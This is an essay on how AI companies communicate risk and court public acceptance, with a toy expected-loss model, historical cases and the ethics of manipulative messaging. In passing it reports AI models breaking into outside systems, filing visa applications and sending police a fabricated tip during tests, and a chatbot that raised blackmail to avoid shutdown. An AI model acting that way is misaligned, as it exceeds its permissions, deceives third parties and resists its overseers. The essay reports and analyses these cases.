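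4. **Comparing the risk with others that people accept.** People may accept a large risk for a large benefit and reject a small one that brings them nothing. A guide for chemical plant managers warned that using its own table of comparisons could "severely damage your credibility".
5. **Showing people that it is a good deal.** Benefits and compensation belong in the discussion, but people may suspect manipulation if the offer sounds good only when described in a certain way.
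6. **Treating people nicely.** A respectful manner removes needless suspicion. A smooth manner makes a poor message worse.
7. **Making people partners.** Residents may know things that experts don't, such as whether their neighbours would follow an evacuation plan. Asking them early gives their answers a chance to change the project.

Each stage adds to the earlier ones rather than replacing them, since a partnership is of little use if the engineers have misjudged the risk. Fischhoff describes this history as speculative and partly personal, and he admits that successful communication is hard to study because the controversy it prevents never happens.

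Experimental evidence supports the stage about respect. Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, gave people invented news stories about a local hazard. Readers thought the risk was greater when the story described an angry, distrustful public meeting than when it described a calm one, even though the risk information was the same.

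Support for partnership rests more on cases such as Östhammar than on experiments. Slovic (1999) argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that public participation would improve the technical analysis and make decisions more legitimate and acceptable. The US National Academies likewise found that public participation and consent in the design and siting of new reactors are likely to be as critical as the reactors' cost and safety. But partners can say no, as the voters of Storuman and Malå did. Fischhoff does not regard this as a failure. He thinks communication should aim for "fewer, but better conflicts" and should not cover up cases where people are getting a bad deal.

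### What carries over to AI

Data centres are the closest match to Yucca Mountain. Their neighbours bear the burdens, have limited control and can organise against a particular building. Advertisements about jobs belong to Fischhoff's fifth stage and, like the film of the truck, they may fail because they address a question that residents were not asking. The Nordic experience suggests that a company would do better to let towns refuse, and to build in those that agree.

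AI companies also start with little public trust, as the Department of Energy did in Nevada, and their internal messages could leak. A company that says it only wants to inform people should expect journalists to compare that statement with its campaign plans.

The British beef campaign is the best warning for public messaging about the most advanced AI systems. Scientists did not yet understand BSE well, just as developers do not fully understand their models, and in both cases being wrong, even if unlikely, could cause many deaths. San Diego could show visitors test results that settled whether its water was safe to drink, but no developer has equivalent results for a model far more capable than today's. An AI campaign that copied San Diego's confidence would therefore be closer to the British government's assurances that beef was safe.

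Other features of AI are new. Several heads of AI companies have publicly warned that their product might wipe out humanity, whereas the nuclear industry gave Nevadans no such warning about its own. Any reassurance from these AI companies will therefore have to overcome their earlier warnings. AI also changes much faster than a waste repository or a variety of corn, so accepting this year's model does not necessarily mean accepting next year's. A local veto also has little effect on a model that a company releases online worldwide.

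The largest difference is that more than a billion people use AI, many of them every day and by choice. Nobody used a waste repository, and GM crops gave most European shoppers no benefit they could notice. Chatbot users can judge the benefits for themselves, which gives AI companies an advantage Monsanto never had. So far, though, Americans have not become more favourable to AI as they have used it more. People also knew beef well, chose it freely and enjoyed it, yet many stopped buying it within days of the government's announcement.

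## What moving money from risk work to messaging does to the risk

The British government's reassurances about beef may have made slaughterhouses less careful, even though the campaign took no money from food safety. Paying for messages about AI out of the budget for risk work could have a similar effect, and would also leave less money for that work. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers helps to show when this could still be worthwhile.

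Let *a* be the share of AI's potential deployment that public acceptance allows, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Let *p* be the chance of a serious failure, *H* the harm that failure would do at full deployment, and *c* the benefit people would lose if nobody deployed AI at all. The expected loss, *L*, is then:

L = apH + (1 − a)c

The first part is the expected harm from the AI that people accept, and the second is the benefit they miss by not accepting the rest. More acceptance increases the expected harm in proportion to pH and reduces the missed benefit in proportion to c. Raising acceptance therefore helps only if c is greater than pH. If H is 1,000 and c is 10, p has to be below 1 percent.

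Suppose p is 0.5 percent and acceptance allows 60 percent of potential deployment. The expected loss is 3 from failures plus 4 from missed benefits, or 7. A campaign that raises deployment to 70 percent without affecting p cuts the loss to 3.5 + 3, or 6.5. But if the campaign's money came from risk work and p rose to 1.5 percent as a result, the loss would be 10.5 + 3, or 13.5.

A much smaller rise in p would also cancel the gain. With a at 0.7, the loss returns to 7 when p reaches about 0.57 percent. So the campaign would do more harm than good if cutting risk work raised the chance of a serious failure by more than about 0.07 percentage points.

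Risk work could also produce the campaign's benefit by itself. With a still at 0.6, reducing p from 0.5 percent to about 0.42 percent lowers the loss to 6.5. A real campaign would probably achieve much less than ten extra points of acceptance. If it raised approval by a lasting 0.7 points, and deployment rose by the same amount, the loss would fall by only 0.035. Risk work could match that by making serious failures just over 1 percent less likely.

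### Where the estimate of p comes from

The case for messaging depends on p being low, and risk assessment is how people find out whether it is. A funder who cuts risk assessment to pay for messaging therefore loses the means to check whether the messaging helps.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of p for advanced AI. *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which Senator Moreno cited two estimates from inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. These are personal judgements about different outcomes, and other experts think the chance of catastrophe is close to zero.

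If p were 10 percent in the illustration, pH would be 100, ten times the benefit of full deployment. H should also be much larger than 1,000 if failure means everyone dies. If H were a million and c stayed at 10, raising acceptance would help only if p were below 0.001 percent. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases would also use a larger c, which would raise that threshold.

Risk assessment can be valuable even if it doesn't make any system safer. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.2 percent or 3 percent. The average is 1.6 percent, which is above the 1 percent threshold, so without more information the best choice is not to deploy, for a loss of 10. If a test revealed the true figure, people could deploy AI fully when p was 0.2 percent, for a loss of 2, and not at all when it was 3 percent, for a loss of 10. The average loss would be 6 instead of 10. The test would also allow more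 deployment than fear would, which is what supporters of acceptance messaging want.

Real assessments are less conclusive, but they do change what is known about the risk. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access and contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe. The extra work revealed a problem, then gave some reassurance about how common it was.

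These incidents also expose a weakness in the formula. Claude broke into the systems during testing, because someone had mistakenly connected it to the open internet. If a serious failure can happen before the public uses a system, the expected harm is pH however much deployment people accept. More acceptance then always reduces the loss, because it adds benefits without adding harm. This strengthens the case for messages paid for with new money, but it makes taking money from risk work look worse. In the same example, the loss would rise from 9 to 18.

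### Whether public concern makes AI safer

The calculation so far assumes that public opinion doesn't affect p, but people on both sides think it does. Some argue that a worried public presses developers to be careful, so a successful campaign would make failures more likely. Others argue that a successful campaign would make failures less likely, because backlash produces bad rules or moves work to less careful developers. The table shows how little p would have to change for this to matter.

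| Situation | a | p | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No campaign | 0.6 | 0.5% | 7.0 |
| Campaign that doesn't affect p | 0.7 | 0.5% | 6.5 |
| Campaign that eases useful pressure on developers | 0.7 | 0.6% | 7.2 |
| Campaign that prevents a harmful backlash | 0.7 | 0.4% | 5.8 |
| Campaign paid for by cutting risk work | 0.7 | 1.5% | 13.5 |

The nuclear industry provides some evidence that fear of losing public tolerance can make companies more careful. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the operators as hostages of each other, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next decade. Federal regulators were tightening their rules at the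 same time, so fear of losing public tolerance can't explain the whole decline.

AI companies have faced similar pressure, partly from politicians. In August 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of members of Congress in demanding more information about security lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic. On September 2, he complained that neither company had answered fully (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). In a follow-up letter, he asked Anthropic whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and a week later Anthropic disclosed the fourth.

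Anthropic had come across that incident in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so the letter did not uncover it. The company might eventually have found it without outside reviewers, but preparing for them led to the discovery. This is good evidence that outside scrutiny can improve risk assessment, but weaker evidence that public concern does, since a company can invite reviewers for other reasons.

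At the end of November, Anthropic postponed work on its latest model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delayed release that would give researchers time to develop better protections against unauthorised hacking, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training. Amodei said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Public hostility may have made the delay easier to justify to investors, but the incidents gave Anthropic a reason to wait whatever the public thought.

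Concern has had a clearer effect on what politicians and companies say about regulation. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. A company can support a future law without changing how it tests its models today, so this doesn't show that p has fallen. Politicians do have an electoral reason to keep up the pressure. In a November NBC exit poll cited in Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

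There is also evidence that alarm can lead to crude measures. In June 2026, a hurried government order took Anthropic's most advanced models offline. Sources in Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026) blamed the government's use of a "blunt instrument" on personal conflicts and a struggle to keep up with the technology. Anthropic had itself unsettled officials and the public by describing one of its models' hacking abilities. Customers who lost access presumably turned to other developers, and the order did nothing to ensure that those developers were more careful.

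But the episode also produced some safeguards. According to a video published with Crilly's *Security expert* (2026), the government lifted its export controls on the models after Anthropic added more protections. The article's headline quotes an expert who called Anthropic's warnings "pure hype". Customers lost access for little benefit if he was right, but if not, even a clumsy order may have reduced the risk. Because the order came from officials, it is better evidence of the effects of alarm in government than of alarm among the public.

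Voters have acted more directly against data centres. Gage reports that the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on them across 10 states. These votes can protect residents from noise or higher electricity bills, but blocking a data centre does not make any AI model safer, and the company may build it somewhere else.

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which public hostility moved advanced AI work to a less careful developer. It could well happen, since a company that finds it hard to build in Ohio might look abroad or lose ground to a less careful rival. Germany's closure of its nuclear plants, which it sped up after the Fukushima disaster, shows that the general worry is reasonable. Coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a working paper that the extra air pollution killed about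 1,100 people a year. That figure does not account for nuclear accidents the closures may have prevented, though the economists judged the benefits of closure to be much smaller than the costs.

Public concern may therefore reduce p when it leads to inspections and disclosure, and increase p when it burdens a careful developer more than a careless one. A campaign that lowers concern in general would weaken both effects. Someone who mainly fears bad rules could get a better result by arguing for good rules than by trying to lower concern.

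### Spending on risk work and on campaigns

Nobody publishes a complete figure for spending on AI risk work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has had a budget of about £66 million a year. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American equivalent in 2024. Open Philanthropy, long the largest charitable funder of AI safety research, offered about $40 million for technical projects in early 2025.

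Most of the people who do this work are at companies or nonprofits. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, around 600 of them on technical research. If each cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would be about $330 million. That figure is rough, because it leaves out most of the computing that safety research needs, and the field has probably grown since.

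Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors ahead of the 2026 midterms. The industry's super PACs had spent about $28 million by early November, well under half of what the British institute spends in a year. Television advertising for AI cost $382.8 million in 2025.

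These totals suggest that the two kinds of spending are of roughly similar size, and that moving even a tenth of the campaign money would be noticeable to a small public evaluation body. But several things make a closer comparison misleading:

- **Purpose.** Most of the campaign money went on elections or selling products, and the $180 million includes Anthropic's donations to groups that want stricter rules.
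- **Overlap.** Work that stops a model from following a hacker's hidden instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell. A company could count all of that work as safety spending, or none of it.
- **Hidden costs.** Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts used staff time and computing power that may not appear under any safety budget.
- **Access.** Evaluators need models to test as well as money. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. More funding would not have helped the institute to test a model it didn't have.

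The totals also can't show what an extra dollar would achieve. That depends on how much p falls when a public body hires another tester, which nobody has measured. A field that spends $330 million a year might have no useful projects left to fund, or it might still lack a crucial test.

There is also no evidence that any of the campaign money was diverted from risk work. Investors who gave $25 million to a super PAC might otherwise have bought more shares. A company is more likely to divert people than money, for example by asking the few researchers who understand a dangerous failure to spend the week preparing reassuring answers for journalists.

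### How a duty to reassure distorts risk assessment

An organisation can underestimate a risk without anyone lying. Suppose there are 100 dangerous flaws to find, and an assessment team's test misses one in ten, so it catches 90. Managers who want good news then order a repeat of every test that found a flaw, but never of a test that found nothing, and they accept the second result. If the repeat also misses one in ten, it wrongly clears 9 of the 90 flaws. The team now misses 19 flaws instead of 10, although the managers can say they only asked for careful checking.

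Repeating the tests would also clear many false alarms, but checking only the results that managers dislike biases the findings. An organisation that raises money by alarming people has the opposite incentive, to recheck reassuring results and publish frightening ones straight away.

Such a bias would make a campaign look better than it is. If p was really 1.5 percent but assessors reported 0.5 percent, a company would believe that raising acceptance from 0.6 to 0.7 cut the expected loss from 7 to 6.5. In fact, the expected loss would rise from 13 to 13.5.

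People in the AI industry already have reasons to prefer good news. *AI Risk Skepticism* argues that people whose careers and stock options depend on AI find it very hard to accept that their product might be unsafe, and compares them to the tobacco company representatives who assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. It also reports that after two researchers published a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted them, worried about how it might affect AI's development and funding. The concern may have been sincere, but a researcher who heard it often enough might choose a less controversial topic.

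Politicians can add to this pressure. In a letter, Senator Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction, and complained that Amodei did not tell people how AI could defend them. A senator has every right to ask about the benefits too, but a company that took the letter as an instruction might start to see an alarming test result as a political problem.

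### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission shows what can happen when one organisation has to both promote a technology and judge its safety. A 1954 law required the commission to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from it.

In 1957, a study for the commission estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. The commission asked the laboratory that did the study to update it in 1964, when companies were planning much larger reactors. The update suggested that as many as 45,000 people could die. The commission did not publish the update, and released the papers only in 1973, after outsiders demanded them.

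By withholding the estimate, the commission left the public and Congress to debate reactor safety with an older one that it knew was out of date. The commission had an argument for withholding it, because newspapers could easily have made such an accident sound likely. The estimate assumed that all the safety systems failed, and it didn't come with a probability. But officials could have published the figure and explained this.

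The commission's priorities also affected what its researchers studied. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development from 1964, favoured a new type, the breeder reactor, and moved money to it from safety research on ordinary reactors. At public hearings in 1972, some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work as promised. Supporters of replacing risk work with messaging would make a similar trade, except that Shaw spent the money on a new product instead of advertisements.

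Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency. Many of the same people moved to the new regulator, so not everyone changed how they worked right away. After Three Mile Island, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. Honest risk assessment probably requires formally separating regulation from promotion, but that separation isn't enough to ensure it.

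### The dispute over Anthropic's disclosures

In October 2026, US officials accused Anthropic of telling them too late about what its models had done. On July 18, while running an automated test on randomly chosen websites, one of the models had sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, posing as someone who might know about the case. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

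*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that a model under test had submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic told the department on October 8. The department had not processed any of the applications, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems.

The police called the delay "unacceptable". An administration official told Curi that Anthropic had been "hiding the ball" when Amodei met Trump in late September, though it isn't clear how much Amodei knew then.

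Anthropic replied that it had come forward once it finished its reviews. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the incidents had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had already disclosed. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

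A company needs some time to find out what happened and whom it affected, and a hasty report might have been wrong. But police could have checked the tip themselves if Anthropic had sent it on the first day, and the agencies couldn't protect themselves from something they didn't know about.

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic did not notice the tip for 72 days, then took another 9 days to tell the police. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by ten weeks, compared with at most 9 days for greater openness. If Anthropic had moved money from monitoring to public relations, it could have announced the incident more smoothly but would probably have found it even later.

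Curi reports that regulators were unsure why AI companies so often publish bad news on Friday nights. The companies might be trying to limit the damage before they sell shares to the public, or their staff might just be inexperienced with Washington. Nothing published so far shows that Anthropic delayed these disclosures to protect its image. But a company that measured its success by public approval would have a reason to delay them, and could easily describe the extra time as a thorough review.

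A company that moved money from risk work to messaging would also have a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic drew criticism because it searched its records and reported what it found, while a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. Counting disclosed incidents can therefore make a careful company look more dangerous than a careless one.

The White House responded through the leaders of its Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI. They announced that reporting was "not optional" for any AI company, but did not say what would happen to companies that stayed silent. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a way of reporting incidents. It also commissioned a report on AI's risks. In the same announcement, the leaders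 had promised that America would "lead the world in Super Intelligence", so the people who will decide which failures companies must report, like the Atomic Energy Commission before them, also have to make the technology succeed.

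## Honesty, manipulation and respect in acceptance messaging

A campaign to raise acceptance of AI could wrong the people it persuades even if it took no money from work on AI risk. Suppose a town approves a data centre after a company's film makes residents ashamed of holding their country back. The data centre might turn out well for everyone, but residents who learned that the company had designed the film to shame them would have a fair complaint. They would have much less to complain about if the company had set out the costs and benefits and argued its case.

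### From lies to open argument

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants others to believe. A company lies if it tells residents that its model passed every safety test when it knows the model failed two.

Outsiders can rarely prove that someone lied, because they would have to know what the speaker believed. In May 2026, US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said of local opposition to data centres that "some of this is foreign-sourced dark money". The investor Gavin Baker suspected a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports a lack of evidence for this theory. But if both men believed it, they were careless rather than lying.

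A company can also mislead people by choosing which true statements to make. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes flyers delivered to residents of Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The flyers promised hundreds of millions of dollars in investment and high-paying careers if residents approved Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data centre. They were misleading if they left out the data centre's use of water and electricity, even if every promised job was real.

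Other messages exploit emotion. Build American AI, the industry group that advertises for data centres, gave social media influencers sample lines such as "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". The script also warned that China could get personal data from the speaker and her children. The words "I just learned" make the sponsor's script sound like a friend sharing something she has found out. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), which reprints parts of an investigation by the magazine WIRED, says that marketing agencies offered deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video.

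Some sponsors hide their involvement. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked activist groups to endorse a set of child safety proposals. According to Futurism, lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition, and outside organisers said they did not know that OpenAI was funding and directing it. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that finding out gave the leader of one nonprofit "a very grimy feeling".

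OpenAI had disclosed some of its involvement. In January 2026, it announced with Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, that it supported a California ballot measure on child safety. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), filed with the state that month, gives the coalition's name with the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But an organiser who has only seen an email wouldn't learn of the sponsorship from a state database.

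OpenAI also argued openly about child safety when it wrote to California's governor in August to support a bill on children's use of companion chatbots (OpenAI, 2026). The company praised its own record, but the governor could see who had written the letter and could ask the bill's opponents for their view.

Real campaigns often combine these methods. Two influencers who posted in favour of American AI labelled their videos as advertisements without naming the sponsor, Build American AI. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. Most of the posts did not mention payment, though one named Build American AI. The investigation inferred the payments mainly from tracking codes in the links.

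### What makes persuasion manipulative

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) groups most of their accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

In one version of the "bypassing reason" account, manipulation is influence that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition fits a hidden sponsor well, but not guilt trips or nagging, which are hard to miss. Some philosophers therefore count any non-rational influence as manipulation, but that seems to condemn graphic pictures of smokers' lungs, and even dressing up for a job interview.

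According to the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, attention to the wrong thing, or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Frightening people is therefore not always manipulative, but making them more afraid than the facts justify is. The philosophers Robert Noggle and Claudia Mills hold that the manipulator must think the state of mind is faulty, while Jason Hanna holds that it must actually be faulty. If Burgum believed a false theory about foreign money, only Hanna's version could count his remark as manipulation.

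In the pressure account, a manipulator penalizes refusal, though not so severely that the person has no real choice. The standard example is a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Build American AI's script ended with "I'm Team USA!!!", which hints that people with doubts are disloyal. President Trump applied much more pressure when he warned that the White House would treat anyone who refused to say "super intelligence" as an enemy.

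The table applies the three accounts to the five kinds of message.

| Message | Bypasses reason? | Tricks? | Pressures? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claim that a model passed every safety test | Yes, the deceit is hidden | Yes | No |
| Flyers that promise only jobs and investment | Partly, if readers can't tell what is missing | Yes, if the omissions mislead | No |
| Influencer script about China and children | Partly, since viewers don't know it is a script | Yes, if it causes more fear than the facts justify | Slightly |
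| Child safety coalition with a hidden sponsor | Yes | Yes, about who is asking | No |
| OpenAI's signed letter | No | No, if its claims are fair | No |

The trickery account handles these examples best. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls it the most influential account, but rejects it. The philosopher Michael Klenk's alternative may be more useful for judging campaigns. He thinks manipulators are careless, in that they want to change what someone thinks, feels or does without caring whether their method shows that person any reason to change.

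Acceptance messaging is prone to this kind of carelessness because it is judged by the approval it wins. Suppose a company tests 20 advertisements and broadcasts whichever one raises approval most. Everyone involved may be honest, but no one checks whether the winning advertisement gave viewers a good reason to approve. The company could fix this by having its safety researchers reject any advertisement they think gives an unfair picture before it tests the rest.

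Another test, based on the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion, is whether persuaders appeal only to reasons they accept themselves. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Groups funded by its rival, Public First Action, also supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Each advertisement may describe its candidate accurately, but a donor can hardly think both descriptions are good reasons to elect someone. An AI company would fail the same test if it promised a town new jobs while telling investors that its product would replace workers.

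Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator seems justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. A common view is that there is a presumption against manipulation, but that it can be outweighed, for example when there is no better way to prevent a great harm. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because people use mild forms of it all the time to put one another at ease.

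### The defence: false fear, selection and simplification

Supporters of acceptance messaging can argue that such messaging also prevents harm. Suppose a hospital's AI system finds tumours that doctors miss, and a patient refuses to let it read her scan because a film made her afraid of all AI. A soothing message that left out a few complications might save her life. The film has already influenced her, so staying silent would not leave her free from influence.

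This is a good reason to speak, but it rarely justifies deception. The hospital could tell her how many tumours the system finds, how often it raises false alarms and that a doctor checks its work. The question of manipulating her would arise only if an honest explanation failed. Even then, the hospital would have to be confident that her fear was unfounded, which is much easier with a tested scan-reading system than with a model that its developers don't fully understand.

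Supporters can also point out that anyone writing a message has to choose what to include and what to put first. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and the order may affect the patient's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this with the case of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door. A company likewise has to choose what to put in an advertisement, but it can do so without misleading people. To check, it could consider whether viewers would change their minds if they learned what it had left out.

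The most serious defence concerns experts speaking to people who can't check the evidence. In *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that it is sometimes right to withhold evidence from people because they are more likely to reach the truth without it. His main example is a judge who keeps a defendant's past crimes or hearsay from a jury because jurors might give them too much weight. *Science communication, paternalism and spillovers* describes epistemic paternalism as interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for the good of their understanding.

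Goldman's argument requires the person withholding evidence to be more reliable than the person denied it. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, disputes the assumption that only experts are entitled to interfere in this way. An expert on language models might still be bad at judging which facts a worried parent needs.

An AI company is not much like Goldman's judge, who has no stake in the verdict, applies published rules to both sides, and can be corrected by a higher court. A company that withholds an alarming test result is more like a defendant who decides what the jury will hear. The judge also wants the jury to reach the truth, whereas an acceptance campaign is meant to win approval whether or not people are right to give it. Goldman's argument therefore supports a campaign only when its organizers would be just as pleased to see people reject an unsafe system.

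In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John uses the case of climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. On his account, people without expertise learn from experts by assuming that they should believe a claim if it meets scientific standards, and that scientific institutions work well enough for the claims they hear to meet those standards. They do not need to know what any individual scientist privately thinks.

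Openness can damage trust in science if people have a false idea of how science works. In 2009, hackers released private emails between climate scientists that showed them squabbling and complaining about critics. Official inquiries found no fraud, but someone who imagined scientists as perfectly detached could easily have concluded that the science was corrupt. Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less* also argues that some forms of openness reduce trust.

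John's critics accept that openness has costs but deny that honesty is optional. Moore (2018) finds the argument "at first glance, quite persuasive", but compares it to medicine in the 1950s, when a doctor might decide that a patient was better off not knowing. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects the idea that experts may lie or conceal things to keep the public's trust. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, argues that science journalism exposes weaknesses in John's position. A reporter who asks a scientist how certain a result is can't do her job if the scientist feels free to give a false answer.

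Even if John is right about climate science, his argument gives AI companies little support. It applies to claims that have met scientific standards, in a field where thousands of researchers at separate institutions check one another's work. The claim that advanced AI is safe has not met any such standard, and much of the evidence belongs to companies that profit if people accept it. The British government's reassurances about beef had the same weakness, because they presented an uncertain judgement as firm.

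An expert can simplify honestly by leaving out only what shouldn't affect the listener's decision. Telling a patient that an AI system "looks for patterns that often mean cancer" omits nearly all the mathematics, and that is fine. But if the system often misses tumours in patients like her, leaving that out would be dishonest.

### Bernays and the engineering of consent

Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations in the United States, defended persuasion on political grounds in *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), calling it "the very essence of the democratic process, the freedom to persuade and suggest". He argued that every leader in a democracy depends on public approval, and that a leader in a crisis "frequently cannot wait for the people to arrive at even general understanding". He noted that the average American adult had only six years of schooling.

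Goldman would withhold evidence so that people are more likely to believe the truth. Bernays started with a goal the leader had already chosen and asked how to win support for it. His consent engineer researches the public's conscious and subconscious motives, picks themes that appeal to them, and creates news events to carry those themes. In 1929, while working for a tobacco company, Bernays arranged for women to smoke in New York's Easter parade as a gesture of freedom, and the public did not know who was behind it.

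Bernays set some limits. He said the consent engineer should arm himself with facts, leaders should try to bring about as complete an understanding as possible, and public relations advisers should refuse clients they consider antisocial. But these limits depend on the conscience of the persuaders, and he admitted that demagogues could use the same techniques just as successfully. He also thought that only people whose actions deserve good will can keep it in the long run, but that others can hold it "long enough to do a lot of damage".

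That admission is a serious problem for messages about AI, because a company could do irreversible damage before people discovered that it had not deserved their good will. Bernays was right that companies and campaigners should be free to persuade, and letting officials decide who may speak would be worse. But a legal right to run an advertisement does not make it honest. His point about urgency also applies poorly to AI. A wartime government may have to act before people understand, but an AI company creates much of the urgency itself by deciding when to release its next model.

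### Warnings under the same tests

Campaigners who warn about AI use many of the same methods. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes how Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, covered a test by Anthropic in which a chatbot raised blackmail as a way to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. He said stories about AI disasters evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

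A fear appeal can be honest. Someone who feels nothing about a real danger has misunderstood it, and a calm statistic may not correct that. On the trickery account, whether the appeal is manipulative depends on whether the fear fits the evidence. Spartz's title may have accurately reflected a detail in the paper but still led viewers to think that an unusual test result was typical of chatbots. He could have kept both the title and the viewers' trust by explaining early in the video how artificial the test was.

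Some warnings present the worst case as the likely one. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research nonprofit Palisade, tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." If he believes this, he is being honest, and "might" leaves room for doubt. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 2 percent but told people to expect it would be deceiving them, even for a good cause. Yudkowsky and Soares may be wrong that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but they argue for that claim openly and appear to believe it.

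Trippenbach and colleagues recommend telling vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", which is harder to defend. They themselves explain that people judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so the story of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot may make such deaths seem more common than they are. A campaigner who expects a story to mislead people about how common a harm is, and tells it without giving any figures, is at best careless in Klenk's sense, even if the aim is only to make people care about AI policy. Adding a sentence saying how rare such deaths are, or that nobody knows, would answer most of the objection.

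Leading with jobs or children because those themes test better is also questionable for a group that mainly fears extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* defends starting with nearer harms, arguing that a parent who first worries about AI companions may come to understand why developers can't make any of these systems completely safe, and so reach "a fuller, more informed picture". Teachers do something similar when they begin with a familiar example.

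This defence works if the group really cares about jobs and children, and tells people about its main concern before asking for their money or signature, but not if it raises children's safety only to attract supporters. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots and later finds that she has joined a campaign to halt superintelligence has much the same complaint as the activists who endorsed OpenAI's coalition. She may also have supported a law that protects children but does nothing about extinction, in which case the deception would have gained the group little.

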